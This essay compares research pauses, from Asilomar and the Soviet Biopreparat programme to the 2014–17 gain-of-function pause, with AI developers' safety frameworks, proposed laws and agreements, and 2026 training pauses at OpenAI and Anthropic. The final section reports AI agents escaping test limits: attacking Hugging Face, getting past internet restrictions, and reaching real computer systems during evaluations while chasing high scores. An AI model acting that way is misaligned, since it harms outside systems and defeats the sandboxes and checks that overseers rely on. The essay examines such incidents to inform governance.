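About 150 people met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Some thought the restrictions had gone too far. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson was annoyed partly because the journal *Nature* had dropped a word from the 1974 letter, which made it appear to ban his long-running research. He asked the members of one panel how many had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions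 the panel proposed. Others wanted more caution. The NIH virologist Andrew Lewis alone wrote a minority report asking for safer DNA carriers before work on animal viruses resumed, and his panel moved towards his position the next day.

On the last morning, the participants agreed that the pause was over and that work should proceed with safeguards. Only four or five opposed the final statement, among them Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the original letter. Cohen objected that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen. The vote came as the lunch bell rang, so some participants may have had doubts they did not raise.

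The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), matched four levels of containment to estimated risk. The lowest required ordinary precautions such as laboratory coats, while the highest required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust. Scientists would still defer experiments that used DNA from highly dangerous organisms, toxin genes, or large cultures that might make harmful products. The organisers expected the levels to change as evidence accumulated, so researchers could get looser rules by showing that an experiment was safe.

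The conference also gave researchers the attractive new task of designing bacteria and DNA carriers that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. It was the kind of molecular biology they already did, and doing it would help them get permission for their other experiments. One group stayed up late during the meeting and had a design on paper by morning.

The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH was the main funder of the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, so a voluntary promise became a condition of federal funding. The rules did not loosen substantially until the end of 1978, long after the seven-month moratorium. In 1977 Berg told a television interviewer that he did not know whether he would do the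 same again, according to Distillations. By 2004 he thought that scientists had gained public trust and avoided restrictive national legislation. Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder* that the safety protocols are still in force in the United States.

Because researchers designed the halt, they also decided what to leave out. Biosafety Now's *spineless again* quotes the historian Susan Wright, who argues that the organisers excluded military and industrial uses because they wanted to support voluntary controls under NIH. Berg replies that those uses were still far off, while the risk to health from planned experiments was immediate. He was wrong about military use. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that three Soviet scientists at the meeting hid their links to their country's biological weapons programme.

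### Biopreparat and the 1972 convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It took effect in March 1975. Governments had to end their institutes' weapons work but could continue to study dangerous organisms for protective and other peaceful purposes, such as developing vaccines. The treaty provided no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

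Soviet leaders used permitted biological research to hide forbidden weapons work. A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat (Zilinskas, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, 2016). The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* dates its founding to 1973 and describes it as a civilian pharmaceutical and vaccine company with some 40 facilities. About half its staff worked on weapons and half on cures, so a visitor could have watched real medical research without learning about the weapons work. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, estimated that it employed about 40,000 people, including 9,000 scientists and engineers (Jonathan Tucker, *Bioweapons from Russia*, Issues in Science and Technology, 1999).

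Weapons scientists at Livermore had offered civil uses for nuclear explosives, whereas Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, offered a military use for genetics. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov, who advised the country's leaders on science, apparently thought that only the promise of weapons would bring enough money to catch up. Several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons research. He supposedly said that the leaders would refuse to pay for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon, though Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal.

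General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military's biological programme, also needed a new argument for it. Some defence officials thought biological weapons were ineffective, and unnecessary now that the Soviet Union had more nuclear weapons. Genetic engineering gave Smirnov a reason to expand a programme that might otherwise have shrunk. This account fits the bureaucratic politics view well, but the government documents are still secret, and Zilinskas relied largely on former Biopreparat staff who had no access to the highest-level decisions.

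The KGB, the Soviet security service, regularly told the staff that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that their own country had to keep up. But President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Soviet officials visited its former laboratories in August 1972, while workers were converting them for cancer research, but the health minister leading the group complained that the visit was superficial. Some scientists found the KGB briefings a crude appeal to patriotism. Most had no independent way to check them. Employees of an AI developer may be in a similar position when their leaders tell them a rival has not paused.

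The treaty lacked a check on compliance, which insiders eventually provided. According to Chas (2022), the programme's full extent emerged only after two senior scientists defected, one in 1989 and the other, Alibek, in 1992. In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered its end. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that Russia's military biological institutes were still closed to outsiders, who therefore could not confirm that all of them had obeyed the order.

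### Paying former weapons scientists

Yeltsin's order came during an economic collapse, and thousands of former weapons staff stopped receiving pay. Between 1990 and 1996 one large Biopreparat centre lost 54% of its staff. Some directors dismissed junior employees to keep their best scientists together, much as the American laboratories had tried to keep their designers during the test bans.

Western governments feared that unpaid specialists would work for other countries' weapons programmes. With Russia, Japan and others, they funded the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1992 and gave former weapons scientists grants for peaceful research. By 1999 it had spent nearly $190 million. Its small grants paid about $400 to $700 a month, while even senior biologists earned an average of $100 and often did not receive it. Iran reportedly offered as much as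 $5,000 a month. Most scientists refused, though colleagues said at least five had gone to Iran. The grants may have helped, but Tucker notes that few Russians wanted to leave their families and friends.

The centre concentrated at first on nuclear and missile experts. Biological weapons specialists took part in only 4% of its projects in 1996, and by 1999 they made up 1,055 of its 17,800 grant recipients, or about 6%. Some conservative members of the US Congress objected that joint research on dangerous diseases could help Russia keep its weapons teams intact. Anne Harrington of the State Department replied that Russia would study these diseases anyway, and that the United States should steer the work in a peaceful direction. Joint projects had also let American scientists into formerly top-secret laboratories.

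A grant that keeps a specialist in civilian research also keeps their skills in use, so access to the laboratory is a valuable part of the bargain. But the payments began after the government had ordered a stop and the money had run out, so they are weak evidence that a similar offer in 1972 would have made the Soviet Union comply.

### The gain-of-function funding pause of 2014–17

Gain-of-function research changes an organism to give it new or stronger abilities. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States reported that they had made bird flu viruses spread between ferrets, which researchers use as a substitute for people. In January 2012 influenza researchers voluntarily suspended this kind of work for a planned 60 days, but the suspension lasted about a year.

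In October 2014, after several safety failures at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants or private funding to pause voluntarily. Tests on naturally occurring viruses were generally exempt, and the head of a funding agency could allow other work urgently needed for public health or national security.

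The NIH director, Francis Collins, said in December 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had later exempted ten, five on influenza and five on MERS. Almost half the projects therefore restarted before the pause ended. This could mean that persistent pressure from researchers weakened the restriction, but some of them had a good case for exemption. Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina, for example, was adapting the MERS virus to infect mice so that laboratories could test vaccines and drugs. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, as any independent virologist could confirm. Other scientists, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, had called in July 2014 for curbs on experiments that might create pandemic viruses, and a rival group soon defended the work.

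NIH also had to decide what the pause covered. In 2016 its staff warned EcoHealth Alliance, a US nonprofit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, that planned experiments on bat coronaviruses appeared to fall under it. According to letters that The Intercept published in 2021, EcoHealth argued that the pause did not apply. It suggested that researchers would stop and notify NIH if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, and NIH accepted a condition of this kind. In 2021 NIH accused EcoHealth of failing to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth denied. This was a small conditional pause in which the restricted party both proposed the danger sign and was responsible for reporting it.

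NIH lifted the funding pause on 19 December 2017, when its parent department adopted new review rules. A departmental panel would examine proposals likely to create, transfer or use a pathogen with enhanced potential to cause a pandemic. Applicants had to show that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method could answer the question as well. The rules exempted disease surveillance and vaccine production, and did not cover privately funded work. The department did not publish its reviewers' names or their reasoning. In 2019 *Science* revealed that the panel had approved projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose experiments had started the dispute. President Trump ordered another funding halt in May 2025, pending a new policy.

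### Comparing the three halts

| Halt | Did staff help design it? | Could an outsider inspect? | Did staff have comparable work? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, they proposed it | No, but scientists had to publish to gain credit | Yes, most experiments and then the design of safer bacteria | No reported breach |
| Soviet biological weapons | No sign that they did | No | Civilian research, which also served as cover; foreign grants only after 1992 | Large, secret breach |
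| Gain-of-function funding | Not the original order, though some negotiated its limits | NIH could review grants but relied on researchers' reports | Partly, through tests on natural viruses and exempted projects | Ten of 21 projects exempted; one disputed case |

These cases partly repeat the nuclear pattern. Scientists in the Soviet and gain-of-function cases looked for another purpose for their work, and Russian directors tried to preserve their best teams. Biologists did much less of this in 1974, probably because their pause was short and did not affect most of their research.

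Staff involvement seems to have helped in 1974, but it could not have replaced inspection in the Soviet Union, where the government itself wanted the breach. An AI company's staff could likewise draft a sensible pause that their leaders later evade. Inspectors also need the power to stop work. In 1978 a British smallpox laboratory was rushing to finish its research before closing, although World Health Organization inspectors had warned that its conditions were unsafe. The virus escaped, probably through an air duct, and killed a woman who worked one floor above (Hoover Institution, 2025).

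Comparable work can make a halt easier to accept, as the design of safer bacteria did after Asilomar, but it can also help hide a breach, as it did at Biopreparat.

Three cases are too few to separate these influences. Even if each variable were a yes or no, there would be eight possible combinations, and the halts also differed in country, secrecy, length and purpose. The cases are famous and were chosen partly because they are well documented, and quieter pauses may have gone differently. The evidence is also uneven, since the main witness to compliance in 1974 organised the moratorium, while much of what outsiders know about Biopreparat comes from people who left it. The influenza researchers' pause of 2012 shows why Asilomar should not be relied on too much. The influenza researchers also designed their own halt and largely kept to it, but they did not settle the dispute, and the government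 stepped in less than two years after they resumed work.

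## Documents: exceptions in company policies and proposed agreements

Almost half the virus projects that the US government paused in 2014 restarted through exemptions, so the wording of a restriction can matter as much as the decision to impose it. For frontier training, the main documents are the developers' own safety frameworks and a few proposals for laws or treaties. All of them let some work continue, and under the company frameworks, each company also decides when to resume the work it has paused.

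### What the company frameworks allow

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of which capabilities would make a model dangerous and how the company will respond. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an early comparison of three frameworks, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's safeguards were insufficient. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, called such commitments relatively vague but defended them as first attempts that companies could test and improve, because rigorous methods might take decades. He suggested that critics look at how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it lists. This approach suits a young field, but easy revision also lets a company weaken its commitments, and each revision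 gives the restricted teams another chance to argue against them.

The table compares three frameworks. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the OpenAI row describes the April 2025 version.

| Framework | When development stops | Who decides | Allowance for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic plans a delay only if it has a significant lead and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | No promised delay without a lead |
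| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | OpenAI halts further development at a "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can reverse the decision | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | The company may put development on hold if available safeguards are insufficient | Internal governance councils | Adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt them |

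No outside body can keep any of these halts in place. OpenAI's halt ends when the company has specified adequate safeguards, so the people who write the specification largely control how long the halt lasts. "Further development" could mean work on one dangerous model or on every larger successor, and a pretraining team would have reason to argue for the narrower meaning.

A company may also have more than one framework. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has both its Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. He takes this as evidence that the company will submit one document for the law and keep a different one "for real". The reason could be more innocent, since lawyers often advise clients to promise a regulator only what the law requires. But staff who object to a halt would have a stronger case if the requirement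 to halt appeared only in the voluntary document.

### Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. The company committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build powerful models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. The one exception was for an emergency in which a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic might then substantially loosen its restrictions in consultation with governments.

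The second version, from October 2024, made the pause more specific. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place and interim measures were not enough, the company would not train another model of equal or greater capability until the security was ready. A footnote added a much broader exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because its own contribution to the total risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

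In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level about a week before first applying that level to a model. The standard no longer required protection against theft by certain employees who already had access to systems that handle model weights. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since defending against a skilled insider is very difficult, but the timing shows how a company can meet a condition by revising it.

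Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced the commitment to pause with published safety roadmaps, regular risk reports and the much weaker plan in the table. Competition, which had been grounds for an exception in 2024, now determined whether the rule applied at all. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei as saying that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If "significant" means more than that, the condition for a delay will rarely hold. Anthropic did postpone a pretraining run that November, though its policy did not require it.

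### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic said it made the change because pausing alone could make the world less safe. It argued that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

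Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making anyone safer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that even a pause by the whole United States might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They conclude that governments should stop everyone. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI drew a milder conclusion from its own pause in September 2026, citing the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

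Critics answer that each developer contributes to the danger, whatever the others do. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, without waiting for guarantees from competitors. He is among those who want developers to stop unilaterally and use the decision to raise public awareness. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei underestimates the American lead over China. Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, and Mowshowitz asks how the company would discover this. Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

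A calculation with invented figures shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If one stops and the others do not change, the chance falls to 19%. Stopping increases the overall risk only if it raises the chance for each of the other two above 14.6%. This could happen if the developer that stopped was a careful one whose research and example had been protecting everyone. Amodei believes a careful developer's example does protect everyone. He says competitors copy good practices once job candidates start choosing employers because of them. He says this works best for the leading company, but adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind, so a developer that paused would not lose all its influence.

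The argument against pausing alone also suits the training teams, who would keep their work if training continued. That is a reason to check the argument, but no evidence has emerged that those teams asked for the 2026 revision.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A developer can also promise to move resources towards safety without stopping any training. In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over four years. Computing power was scarce, so keeping the pledge would leave less for other teams.

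In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI dissolved the team as a separate unit. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving 20% and that leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more GPUs. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this. The sources were anonymous and probably sympathetic to the team, but their account agrees with what Leike said under his own name.

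The pledge's wording would have made it hard to check whether OpenAI kept it, even with good records. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and its total doubled every year. A constant 20 units for the team would be 20% of the total in the first year but 2.5% in the fourth. If the company read the pledge as 20 units spread over four years, the team would receive five units a year, or about 0.6% of the total in the fourth year. A manager could defend either reading and still turn down most of the team's requests.

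The episode suggests that a public promise does not bind the people who allocate chips unless it comes with a schedule and someone outside the competing teams to enforce it. It is weaker evidence that technical units resisted. Research and product teams gained from the refusals, but *Fortune*'s sources blamed the company's leaders, and no public account shows what the other teams asked for.

### Amodei's proposed waiting period

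In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proposals for government oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the evaluator OpenAI proposed could not block a model's deployment, whereas Anthropic's proposal would have let the government block or reverse deployments that failed its tests. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for developers to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His second essay, in November, turned this into five principles for American law, including the power to block training and internal use.

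The fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. It would bar anyone from using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after its developer finished it. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. UA.News reports that Amodei allows narrow exceptions for safety and compliance work. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version with a 14-day wait.

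The wait would delay progress by less than its full length, because researchers could continue without the new model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *T* days delays progress by *T*(1 − 1/*s*) days. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Even if all of that help came from the newest model, so that *s* was 2, a 60–90 day wait would delay progress by only 30–45 days. The actual delay would be shorter because older models would still be available. But if a future model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would delay progress by 54–81 days. The rule would therefore slow progress most when self-improvement, which Amodei wants to slow, was fastest.

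Häggström objects that such delays are too short to matter. He supposes that six generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where humans lose control, and calculates that waiting 14 days for each would gain at most 84 days. The same generous calculation gives 360–540 days for the legal version. That could be enough for governments to respond to a warning, but not for the decades of research that some critics think necessary.

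The word "significantly" could create a loophole. Suppose the law applied to any model at least 10% more capable than the one before it, on some agreed scale. A developer could make three successive improvements of 9% and end with a model almost 30% more capable without having to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

Amodei's fifth principle would restrict training more directly. He prefers to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He would let an agency set the thresholds and does not propose values himself, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. His approach would probably restrict less research than a limit on computing power, since a team could run any number of experiments below the thresholds. But it would rely on accurate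 capability tests, which the training teams often understand best.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI replied within hours. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company, argues that human control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. Under its proposal, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before building a more powerful system. The first threshold would depend on whether people can reliably monitor the model's behaviour.

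The limit could rise as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. Anyone who wanted to raise it could therefore argue that people had become more capable, perhaps because they had better AI assistants. OpenAI would need to say whether the comparison was with people working without those assistants or with people using them.

OpenAI proposes to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model assigns probability *P* to a text divided into *N* pieces, its perplexity is *P*^(−1/*N*), and a lower number means better prediction. But developers divide text differently. For example, two models might both assign a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰ to the same passage. If one divides it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,500, their perplexities are 8 and 4, although they predicted the passage equally well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub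 Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate the measure differently, which makes comparison difficult.

A shared way of dividing text would fix that problem, but perplexity would still not measure some gains from RL, which can make a model more useful without improving its prediction of ordinary text. If a limit relied heavily on perplexity, a developer could move researchers from pretraining to RL and keep increasing capability. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, and how well the limit worked would depend largely on which ones were chosen.

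UA.News observed that OpenAI's statement explained neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Eight days earlier, Pachocki had gone further and suggested that voluntary frameworks might have to become widely mandated standards. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* says this could involve auditors, governments or international bodies. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported that in September the company had also made fully autonomous self-improvement conditional on safety and "informed democratic choices". Until a government turns such statements into law, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

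### A draft agreement that restricts research

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt, have set out how an international ban might work. Their ban would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

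The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The ceiling is a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP in the proposals cited by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Some models that are already public took more computing than the ceiling allows, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could continue to use existing models.

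The agreement would also forbid clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At half its maximum speed, an H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second in low-precision training. A permitted cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for approval, and about two years to reach the absolute ceiling. Someone could exceed the lower limit with unmonitored chips, but a secret frontier run would be much harder.

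Even with limits on chips, researchers could still find methods that achieve more with the same computing power. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban would cover small experiments, which most company pauses leave out, but it is also the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because developing an algorithm may require only a few chips and a researcher's notes. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, so the technical staff under restriction would also be the main witnesses to any breach, as they were in the Soviet weapons programme.

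An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues want changes to require the agreement of only a few countries, so that the rules can keep up with the technology. A small council could quickly tighten the limits, or loosen them if both governments wanted to resume frontier training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

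### One project under different rules

A developer's safety team might want to use a newly finished frontier model during its first month to build an automatic checker that detects cheating in AI agents' work. Training the checker would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The safety purpose is real, but a checker that can tell a correct solution from a fake one could also provide better rewards for RL, and so make the next model more capable.

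| Rule | Likely classification | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Permitted as safety work, or delayed for 60–90 days | Whether the exception covers a tool that could also help train the next model |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Encouraged, if the checker itself is below the limit | Better monitoring helps a developer pass the first threshold |
| Draft agreement | Banned | The run exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP |
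| Draft agreement, with the checker reduced to 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may still be banned | Whether the research advances AI towards superintelligence |

Under Amodei's rule, the safety team could separate the two uses by keeping the checker out of RL until the wait ended. An engineer from outside both teams could confirm this by inspecting the training records. Separating what people learned would be harder, because a researcher who had discovered how to recognise cheating would remember the method when designing rewards for the next model. The designers of Plowshare's clean nuclear explosives had the same problem.

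The draft agreement's numerical ceiling avoids much of this argument, but it could also stop safety research that needs large models. Its supporters would accept that loss because they think developers are unlikely to solve the safety problem in time anyway, whereas Amodei expects safety research on frontier models to help solve it.

### Where exemptions come from

An exemption does not show that a technical unit lobbied for it. Scher and colleagues, who have no frontier training programme to protect, exempted small training runs and existing models because banning those would be a heavy burden and add little safety. Amodei's exception for safety work could have an equally simple reason, since a wait intended to let safety catch up would make little sense if it stopped safety research.

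Companies lobby over these texts. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of its senior lobbyists then promised to revise it. UA.News reported that the revisions would address whether federal rules should override state laws. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain regulation that favoured it. The published accounts do not connect the bill to a demand from Anthropic's pretraining or RL teams. To show that a team had shaped an exemption, an investigator would need earlier drafts, internal messages or testimony about who asked for the change.

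### Disclosing who can order a halt

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to create some of that evidence. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the work while stopping can still make a difference, with consequences if they fail to act. They want every developer to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
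- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An adequate answer would include a named person, a date when the arrangement took effect, a number others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that had never tested its authority to stop would have to admit that. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that, at most laboratories, an outsider can currently ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

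They also want a record of each important decision, written before anyone acts on it. The record would name who made the decision, who supplied evidence and who objected, and would later include the outcome. An independent supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary without the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object safely. The requirement would also cover earlier decisions, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to treat as minor.

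To answer the third question, a company would have to publish how long it takes to build a model and how long it takes to check one. Suppose a developer builds a model every eight weeks but needs 12 weeks to check each one, and can check only one at a time. After 48 weeks it would have built six models but finished checking only three. Its leaders would then have to slow down, check faster or admit that they were using unchecked models.

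Rosenbacke and colleagues compared their questions with 50 older safeguards, such as the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line. They found that almost all had started as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. They therefore ask developers at first only to publish their answers, which would not require anyone to slow down. A contract could later give an outsider the power to stop work, and a law could make the arrangement permanent.

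The paper acknowledges that publication alone would not stop a determined company. The records it proposes would be most useful for finding warnings that leaders had ignored so they could continue. To detect resistance to a pause, a developer would need to apply the same rules to decisions that weaken the pause. For each exemption or early restart, the developer would have to record which team requested it, what evidence the team gave and who approved it.

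## Observed cases: what OpenAI and Anthropic stopped and continued in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some frontier training twice in 2026. All four pauses were voluntary, so the companies chose what to stop, when to resume and how much to tell the public. Three followed incidents in which AI agents broke the limits of a test or training run. In the fourth, Anthropic delayed a pretraining run from November to January. The company has published more about this delay than about the other pauses, including what work its researchers continued.

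### OpenAI's halts in August and September

OpenAI's first halt came after agents from one of its own tests attacked Hugging Face in July. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the RL meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. As described, the halt did not cover pretraining or RL run purely as an experiment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a longer restriction on the company's largest planned RL run, which stayed on hold until 28 August. The two weeks in most headlines refer to the shorter restriction.

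OpenAI brought in outside reviewers, including the AI safety research group Redwood Research. Redwood concluded that the agents had been pursuing a high score rather than a longer-term scheme, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). This finding did not establish which training jobs OpenAI had stopped, or for how long.

The September halt was wider. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's limits on internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run and then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the halt to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

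OpenAI's wording is ambiguous. Tool use means letting a model operate other software, such as a web browser. If "with tool-use" describes only inference, OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models. If it also describes training, pretraining could have continued, because a model usually learns to predict text at that stage without tools. The press took the statement to mean that training had stopped. Engineers deciding which jobs to shut down would have needed more precise wording, and a team that wanted to keep a pretraining run going could have argued that OpenAI had stopped only training with tool use.

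It is also unclear how long this halt lasted. One news aggregator put it at 11 days, which would mean it ended in early October, but that figure is unconfirmed. OpenAI gave no date in its announcement, saying only that it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations. An RL environment is a simulated setting where a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Nolan reported that the pause followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

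Anthropic gave more detail in October in its S-1, the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that four models had reached real computer systems during evaluations, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. In the filing, Anthropic attributed this to an error that left a test environment connected to the internet.

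A pause defined by environment lets RL continue in every environment that the company considers safe enough, so its effect depends on who classifies the environments. The RL team probably knows them best, and it would also lose work if more of them counted as higher-risk. Anthropic's announcement established that some RL stopped, but showing how much would require a list of environments and the computing power each had been using.

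Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers from product teams to security work, which did not directly shrink the teams that trained frontier models. Nolan reported that these moves began in April, before the July reports, so the pause cannot have caused them all. Anthropic also tightened access to its systems, blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and built a monitor that ends a task when a model appears to be trying to escape its test environment.

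Outsiders learned of the two-week halt at OpenAI and the summer pause at Anthropic only when the companies described them afterwards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan the pauses were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that others could predict and verify, and thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent further incidents.

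| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic, November to January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Agents' attack on Hugging Face | Agent got past limits on internet access | Unauthorised actions by models during tests | No incident, according to Amodei |
| Work stopped | Some RL on the latest models; the largest planned RL run | The affected run, then other work on the most capable models | Higher-risk RL environments; some cybersecurity evaluations | Start of pretraining for the next model |
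| Work continued | Customer-facing products | Work on less capable models, by implication | RL in other environments, by implication | Smaller-scale research; sale of existing models |
| Staff moved | Shift towards safety, number unknown | Unknown | About 150 product engineers, from April | Dozens, then more than 100 others |
| Length | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Unconfirmed | Several weeks | At least six weeks |
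| Condition for restarting | Stronger isolation and monitoring, by implication | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | Unknown | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety and security progress |
| Outside check | METR and Redwood reviewed the incident | Unknown | METR to review the incidents | No known check of the dates |

### The delayed pretraining run

Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models "by at least six weeks, from November to January". He said that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training them, and that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

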